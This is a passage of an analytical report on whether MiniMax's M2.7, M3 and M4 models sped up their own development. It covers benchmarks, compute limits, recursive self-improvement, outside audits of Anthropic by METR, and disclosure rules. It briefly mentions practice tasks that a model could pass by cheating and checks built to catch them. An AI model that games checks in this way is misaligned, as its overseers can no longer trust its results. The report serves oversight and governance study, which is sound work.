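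M2.7 ranked 19th on BridgeBench, which tests whether a model can turn a request in ordinary language into working code, while M2.5 ranked 12th. If M2.5's rank dates from February, newer rivals may explain some of the fall, but if both ranks come from the same table, M2.7 did worse. The result is slightly awkward because coding was the subject of M2.7's hundred-round loop. But the loop improved one of MiniMax's internal scaffolds, which BridgeBench presumably doesn't use.

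Showing that improvements compound would require at least two successive gains on the same scale, and Artificial Analysis has changed its scale since March. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that in December, M4 scored 47 and M3 scored 19. Because the scales differ, this 28-point gain can't be compared directly with the 8-point gain from M2.5 to M2.7. It also took more than five times as long.

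M4's largest gains came on very hard tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, in which agents work through a command line, M3 solved 2 percent of the tasks and M4 solved 56 percent. Part of that jump comes from the test's difficulty. If most of the tasks are slightly too hard for one model, a moderately better model may solve many of them. The same improvement might add only a few points on an easier test.

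Ranks aren't affected by the change of scale, and they don't suggest that MiniMax was pulling ahead. The hands-on review *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026) reports that M4 came 12th overall, behind 11 closed models, and tied for first among open ones. But MiniMax's rivals also use AI in their research, so its own progress could have sped up even as it fell further behind them.

### Larger models and longer gaps

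The table shows MiniMax's main releases in 2026. It leaves out M3.1 Flash, which came out between M3 and M4. Including it would shorten the last gap.

| Model | Release date | Weights | Time since the previous main release |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 12 February | 230 billion | |
| M2.7 | 18 March | 230 billion | 5 weeks |
| M3 | 1 June | 428 billion | 11 weeks |
| M4 | 3 December | 2.74 trillion | 26 weeks |

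These gaps reflect different kinds of work. M2.7 has the same network design as M2.5, so MiniMax could have continued training the existing weights. M3 has a new design and learned from text and images together from the first training step, so MiniMax had to pretrain it from scratch.

Larger models also take more computing to train. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. M2.7 uses 9.8 billion weights at a time and M4 uses 66 billion, so training M4 on the same amount of text takes about 6.7 times as much computing. If the five weeks before M2.7 had consisted entirely of training, the same training would have taken about 33 weeks for M4 on the same chips, but M4 came out after 26 weeks. This calculation is too crude to show that MiniMax got faster, but adjusting for size can reverse the apparent slowdown.

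The time between releases is also a poor measure of development time, because MiniMax worked on several models at once. M3 was already in training in March or April, according to 虎嗅's *我见证了 MiniMax 的“至暗时刻”* (2026), an account of M3's launch by a journalist who spent June inside the company. MiniMax began designing M4 about a year before its release, which was before either M2.5 or M2.7 came out. M2.7 could therefore have helped only with the later stages of both projects.

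For the same reason, a short gap before the next model would not be evidence that research had sped up. MiniMax is already developing M4.1, and its head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, says the company has found a way to expand reinforcement learning, according to IT之家. If M4.1 starts from M4's weights, it could arrive as quickly as M2.7 did even if the pace of research had not increased.

### Limited chips

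MiniMax says "persistent compute constraints" have made very large models harder to train. It was mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, which is relatively scarce in China. An agent needs a lot of this memory on long tasks because the model stores intermediate results for all the text it has already read.

MiniMax redesigned M4's attention mechanism, the part of the network that uses earlier text, so that these stored results take up a quarter as much space as before. It also moved most of them to solid-state drives, which are slower but much easier to obtain. M4 can therefore run efficiently on Huawei's 950DT, a chip with half the memory of Nvidia's GB300 and, by MiniMax's figures, 13 percent of its computing power.

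The shortage limited research as well as the finished product. Reinforcement learning and evaluation took 30 to 40 percent of MiniMax's research and development computing. With no chips free for extra experiments, an AI system could do a growing share of the company's work without speeding up releases.

MiniMax's computing power was not fixed either. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026), a post about its reinforcement learning system, describes training on clusters of 10,000 chips. The company also found ways to do more with each chip. For example, 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, a summary of the M4 technical report, reports that M4 practised on the early parts of long tasks before moving on to the whole, and learned roughly as much in about 40 percent of the usual chip time. A software-driven acceleration would need many such savings in chip time, but an outsider couldn't tell whether people or agents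 found this one.

### M3's research demonstrations

In March, Wes Roth asked what M3 would look like if M2.7 helped build it. The M3 announcement doesn't describe any part M2.7 played in M3's development, mention self-evolution, or estimate AI's share of the work. The only use of M2.7 it describes is grading M3 and its rivals on a banking benchmark.

MiniMax instead described three tests of M3's ability to do research and engineering. In the first, M3 had to reproduce an award-winning 2025 paper on how language models change during fine-tuning. It worked alone for nearly 12 hours, saved 18 versions of its code and produced 23 figures. It reproduced the main experiments, including one showing that training a model to avoid bad answers can also make good answers less likely, and confirmed that the paper's remedy worked.

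This skill is useful to a laboratory because researchers often rebuild a published method before trying to improve it. But the paper supplied the question, the method and the expected result, so M3 could check its progress against them. M3's training data may also have included the paper.

In the second test, M3 had to write a fast program for multiplying matrices on Nvidia chips, an operation that takes up much of the computing in a language model. M3 began with a code skeleton that didn't run. Over about 24 hours it submitted 147 versions, using the measured speed of each to decide what to try next. Its first working version used 7.6 percent of the chip's peak computing power, and its best used 71.3 percent. MiniMax says an experienced team would need one to two weeks to write a program of this quality.

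The best version was the 145th. Most other models stopped making progress within 30 submissions and ended their runs, so continuing to submit seems to have mattered a great deal. The 9.4-fold speed-up depends on how slow M3's first attempt was, unlike the final 71.3 percent, which means that even a perfect program could have been only 1.4 times faster.

This resembles M2.7's hundred-round loop, but MiniMax documents it much better, giving the starting point, the result, the number of attempts and the time. A program's speed also varies much less between runs than an agent's success on a set of coding tasks, so M3 is less likely to have kept a lucky result. But M3 was improving a separate program, not its own harness or weights. A faster program could make later models cheaper to run, although MiniMax doesn't say that it used this one.

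The third test, PostTrainBench, was the closest to building a successor. M3 had 12 hours to teach mathematics, science, coding and tool use to four models that had only been pretrained. It made the training data, chose the methods, ran the training and adjusted its plans based on the results, without human help. It scored 0.37, compared with 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.39 for GPT-5.5.

MiniMax presented this as a test of more open-ended research. M3 had a lot of freedom over data and methods, but five existing benchmarks defined success. The test still shows that M3 could carry out a whole sequence of later training stages by itself, which MiniMax had not claimed for M2.7. It doesn't show whether M3 did any such work on M4.

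### Self-improvement returns with M4

MiniMax lists "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) among M4's strengths, alongside coding and chip design. That treats RSI as a kind of task a model can be good at, whereas the M2.7 announcement used "self-evolution" to describe how the model was made.

According to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), MiniMax also disclosed that, while developing M4, it relied heavily on early versions of the model for building data, reinforcement learning, improving infrastructure and monitoring training. About 15 percent of all computing for post-training research and development (the work after pretraining) went to improving these models and their successors with the models' own help.

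M2.7's 30 to 50 percent was a share of a workflow and M4's 15 percent is a share of computing, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI did less of the work. If the 15 percent covers only the running of the agents, they may have done most of the work, because reading logs and writing code takes little computing compared with training a model. If it also covers the experiments they launched, the other 85 percent of the computing went to work they did not lead. Without knowing which it covers, we can't tell from the figure whether M4 contributed more to its own development than M2.7 did.

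But the list of jobs is broader for M4 than it was for M2.7. With M4, MiniMax counts the automated construction of training data as self-evolution, which it did not do in March.

雷峰网 reports that MiniMax made that training data with MSynth, a system that builds practice tasks, each with a request, a working environment and a way to check the answer. Some tasks target the model's known weaknesses, and others come from its failures in real use. In an automatic checking process, an "author" builds the task, a "solver" tries it independently, and a "reviewer" looks for faulty scoring, such as checks that reject a correct solution or that a model can pass by cheating.

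This process could become recursive if better models wrote better tasks, which trained better models in turn. But people designed the procedure. Showing that the gains compound would require comparing the tasks that successive models write. MiniMax could, for instance, train two copies of a small model, one on tasks from M3 and one on tasks from M4.

MiniMax also trained M4 using 28 specialist models, which all began as the same model and were each trained on a different kind of task. To combine their abilities, MiniMax had a general model attempt the tasks while the relevant specialist scored each piece of text it produced. The specialists helped to train another model, but they followed a fixed procedure and did not decide what to try next.

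In its main demonstration of M4's endurance, MiniMax had the model build a web browser from an empty folder. M4 worked for 24 hours, used its tools more than 4,000 times and wrote about 120,000 lines of code. *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (mochongyu, 2026), an outside review, reports that M4 built a ticket-sales page with a three-dimensional stadium in an hour and a half, finding and fixing its own faults as it worked. Both are impressive engineering, but they test M4's ability to build software, not its judgement about research.

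### Yan Junjie's explanation

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, mostly credits people and infrastructure for the progress from M3 to M4. When M3 launched, users objected to a new pricing scheme, and MiniMax's shares closed 15.71 percent lower that day. Yan apologised at a staff meeting soon afterwards for results that had fallen short of expectations, according to Huxiu (虎嗅).

Yan gave a fuller account at a company event on 6 December, reported by 凤凰网科技. When MiniMax developed M3, only one department was working on language models. The company then reorganised, and for five months everyone worked towards the single goal of a more capable model. Over the past year, MiniMax had also rebuilt almost 80 percent of its infrastructure, including its computing clusters, storage and the isolated environments in which agents practise.

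Yan described a feedback loop but emphasised the human part of it. He said progress becomes very fast when specialists can work on improving the model directly instead of only supplying data or evaluations. In the reported remarks, he does not credit AI systems with doing research. The company disclosed the 15 percent figure, which appears separately in the same article.

AI may still have helped more than Yan's account suggests. Agents could have done much of the coding needed to rebuild the infrastructure, and a founder speaking to business partners has reason to emphasise the company's organisation. But his explanation is enough to account for a large improvement without any compounding. MiniMax put far more of its staff on a model more than six times as large, and gave it much more reinforcement learning. Yan also said M4 was probably the best model in China, but might have earned only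 50 points by MiniMax's own standards.

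## Can outsiders check what a company says about automated research?

Outsiders can check how capable M2.7 is, but not how much of its own development it did. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and rerun the benchmarks. The evidence about who did the work is in MiniMax's internal experiment logs, code reviews and staff calendars. Anthropic has let outside evaluators examine records of this kind, who found errors and ambiguities that were not apparent from its public reports. Most existing rules don't require companies to provide such records.

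### What the published weights can show

Many people can test M2.7, since Hugging Face counted 908,553 downloads in a single month. The model's page there lists a score of 56.2 on SWE-bench Pro, but not who ran the test. MiniMax reports 56.22 on the same benchmark, so the listed score may be the company's own. The Artificial Analysis index is more clearly an outside measurement.

All these scores measure what the finished model can do. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

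Outsiders could get somewhat closer by repeating the hundred-round loop. They would put the public model in an open coding scaffold, let it edit that scaffold for 100 rounds against one set of tasks, and compare the first and last versions on another set to see whether any gains carry over. When Ren and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a different model, they found a large gain on the tasks that guided it and almost none on others.

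But a rerun would test whether M2.7 can improve a scaffold, not whether it did so at MiniMax. If the score rose by only 5 percent, the company could fairly reply that its own scaffold had more faults to fix. A 40 percent rise would make MiniMax's claim more plausible, but the volunteers might have started from a worse scaffold. The released model may also be better than the internal version that ran the loop. Outsiders can't repeat the work for the reinforcement learning team at all, because they would need MiniMax's harness, training code and researchers.

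Public models can also mislead outsiders about how fast a laboratory is progressing. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

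MiniMax has a commercial reason to make self-evolution sound impressive. Its Hugging Face page lists self-evolution before every other ability, and further down links to the company's agent product, paid API and subscription plan. MiniMax also has shareholders to impress. This doesn't make the claim false, but MiniMax benefits when people read a vague number generously, so it has little reason to make the number precise.

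OpenAI and Anthropic also sell agents and benefit if customers believe their models can do research. Unlike MiniMax's launch post, their publications include warnings. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement. It adds that in December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

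A warning about a product's power is partly an advertisement for it, but some people make sacrifices to give one. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the company in September rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI, and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Someone who gives up a job over the risk probably believes the risk is real, but that doesn't show how much of the research AI is doing.

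A company can also have a reason to understate how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this speed-up, and crossing one can mean new obligations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up but put the factor at less than 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

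The public wording, "less than 2," covers 1.1 as well as 1.97, so anyone who read only that version would have thought the company was further from the line than it was. There is no sign that Anthropic chose the wording to mislead, and its own estimate was uncertain.

### What evaluators found inside Anthropic

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. One piece of evidence was a survey of staff who used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some private material and found that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but judged that the report's evidence did not establish it.

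A reader with only the published summary could hardly have found the miscounted answer. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR's autumn investigation of the pace of research at Anthropic was much larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

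Even with this access, METR could not estimate the acceleration precisely. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmark data. Internal records would probably not give a precise figure for MiniMax either, but they would show what its 30 to 50 percent referred to.

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the resulting report. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least tell when important evidence is missing. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help competitors.

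MiniMax may have good reason to hide the code of its research harness, but it has much less reason to withhold the number of tasks in its evaluation set or the scaffold's score on a held-out test, because those figures would be of almost no use to a rival.

There is also a case for publishing evidence before auditing claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The argument applies to MiniMax's figure of "30 to 50 percent", which an auditor could not verify without first knowing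 what it is a percentage of.

### What would settle the claim

Anthropic's more recent figures are a better model for disclosure than its lines-of-code figure. In September, the company said that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, while people still supervise it (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). The figure had been 1 percent five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September paper from GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

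Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives the 26 percent figure, also recommends tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how laboratories divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. GovAI wants governments to make companies report similar indicators. It would also have them report whether and how AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, which would matter a great deal for M2.7. The GovAI proposal's authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

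For M2.7, five disclosures would answer most of the open questions.

| What MiniMax could publish | What readers would learn |
|---|---|
| Staff hours on each research task, before and after M2.7 | Whether the agent saved much time or took over only short steps |
| Results on the same tasks with and without M2.7 | How much faster the model made the work |
| Scores of the first and last scaffold on held-out tasks | Whether the 30 percent gain was real |
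| Computing used by the loop and by the agent's experiments | Whether another method would have achieved more for the same cost |
| A log of who proposed, changed and approved each experiment | Which decisions people made |

The staff hours are probably the most useful item. Suppose a team used to spend 1,000 hours a month on experiments, and M2.7 took over tasks that had taken 400 of those hours. If people now spend 150 hours checking and repairing the agent's work, the team saves 250 hours. MiniMax could truthfully say that the agent handles 40 percent of the workload, although the team's hours have fallen by only 25 percent.

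Checking a company's claims requires an agreed list of tasks, or each company will divide up the work in the way that suits it. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is a US government database that describes each occupation by the tasks it involves. A common list like this for AI research would let readers compare MiniMax's share with Anthropic's, which they can't do now.

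A record of decisions would be easier to produce. MiniMax's agent already files merge requests, and software teams normally keep a history of who wrote and approved each one. The company could pick 200 merge requests at random and count how many its researchers accepted without changes. If they accepted 40 percent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The sample would not include decisions that never appear in code, such as dropping a line of research, so somebody would have to record those separately.

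The comparison with and without AI is the hardest to arrange, because METR found that many developers now refuse to work without it. MiniMax could avoid this problem by giving some researchers M2.7 and others M2.5. That comparison would also be more relevant to recursion, because it would show whether the newer model was better at helping to build the next one.

Disclosure also has to be quick. The AI Security Institute warns that faster AI progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. METR's review of Anthropic's February report appeared in May and covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but by then Anthropic already had the more capable Mythos Preview.

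### What company policies and laws ask for

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a safety framework that names levels of research automation at which stronger safeguards should apply. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level was fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's 2025 framework had one level for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another for a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

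A company that sets such a threshold also measures how much AI helps its researchers and judges whether it has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra thought after reading METR's autumn findings that Anthropic had also passed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

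MiniMax's Hugging Face page for M2.7 mentions no safety framework and no level of self-evolution at which the company would add safeguards or stop. Voluntary openness has also declined across the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40.

The British government has so far relied on cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. A parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says British regulation lacks, among other things, legal powers to gain access to models, independent verification of safety claims,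 and controls on how companies use models internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It does not require them to publish how much of their research AI does. The European Union's voluntary code of practice includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess the most serious risks. Signatories report their assessments to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

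M2.7 is probably too small to come under either set of requirements. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. M2.7 uses 9.8 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the EU threshold after about 170 trillion tokens and California's after about 1,700 trillion. Developers typically train on tens of trillions. M4 uses 66 billion weights at a time and would reach the EU threshold after about 25 trillion tokens, so it may well be covered if MiniMax offers it in Europe.

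These thresholds make sense for dangers that grow with a model's size, but they are a poor guide to how much of a company's research its agents do. A small, cheap model that runs all day may do more of that work than a large one that staff use sparingly.

MiniMax does its research in China, where the 2023 interim measures on generative AI require security assessments and algorithm filings for certain services offered to the public. The measures exempt research and development not offered to the public, which would include the harnesses in which M2.7 worked on its own development.
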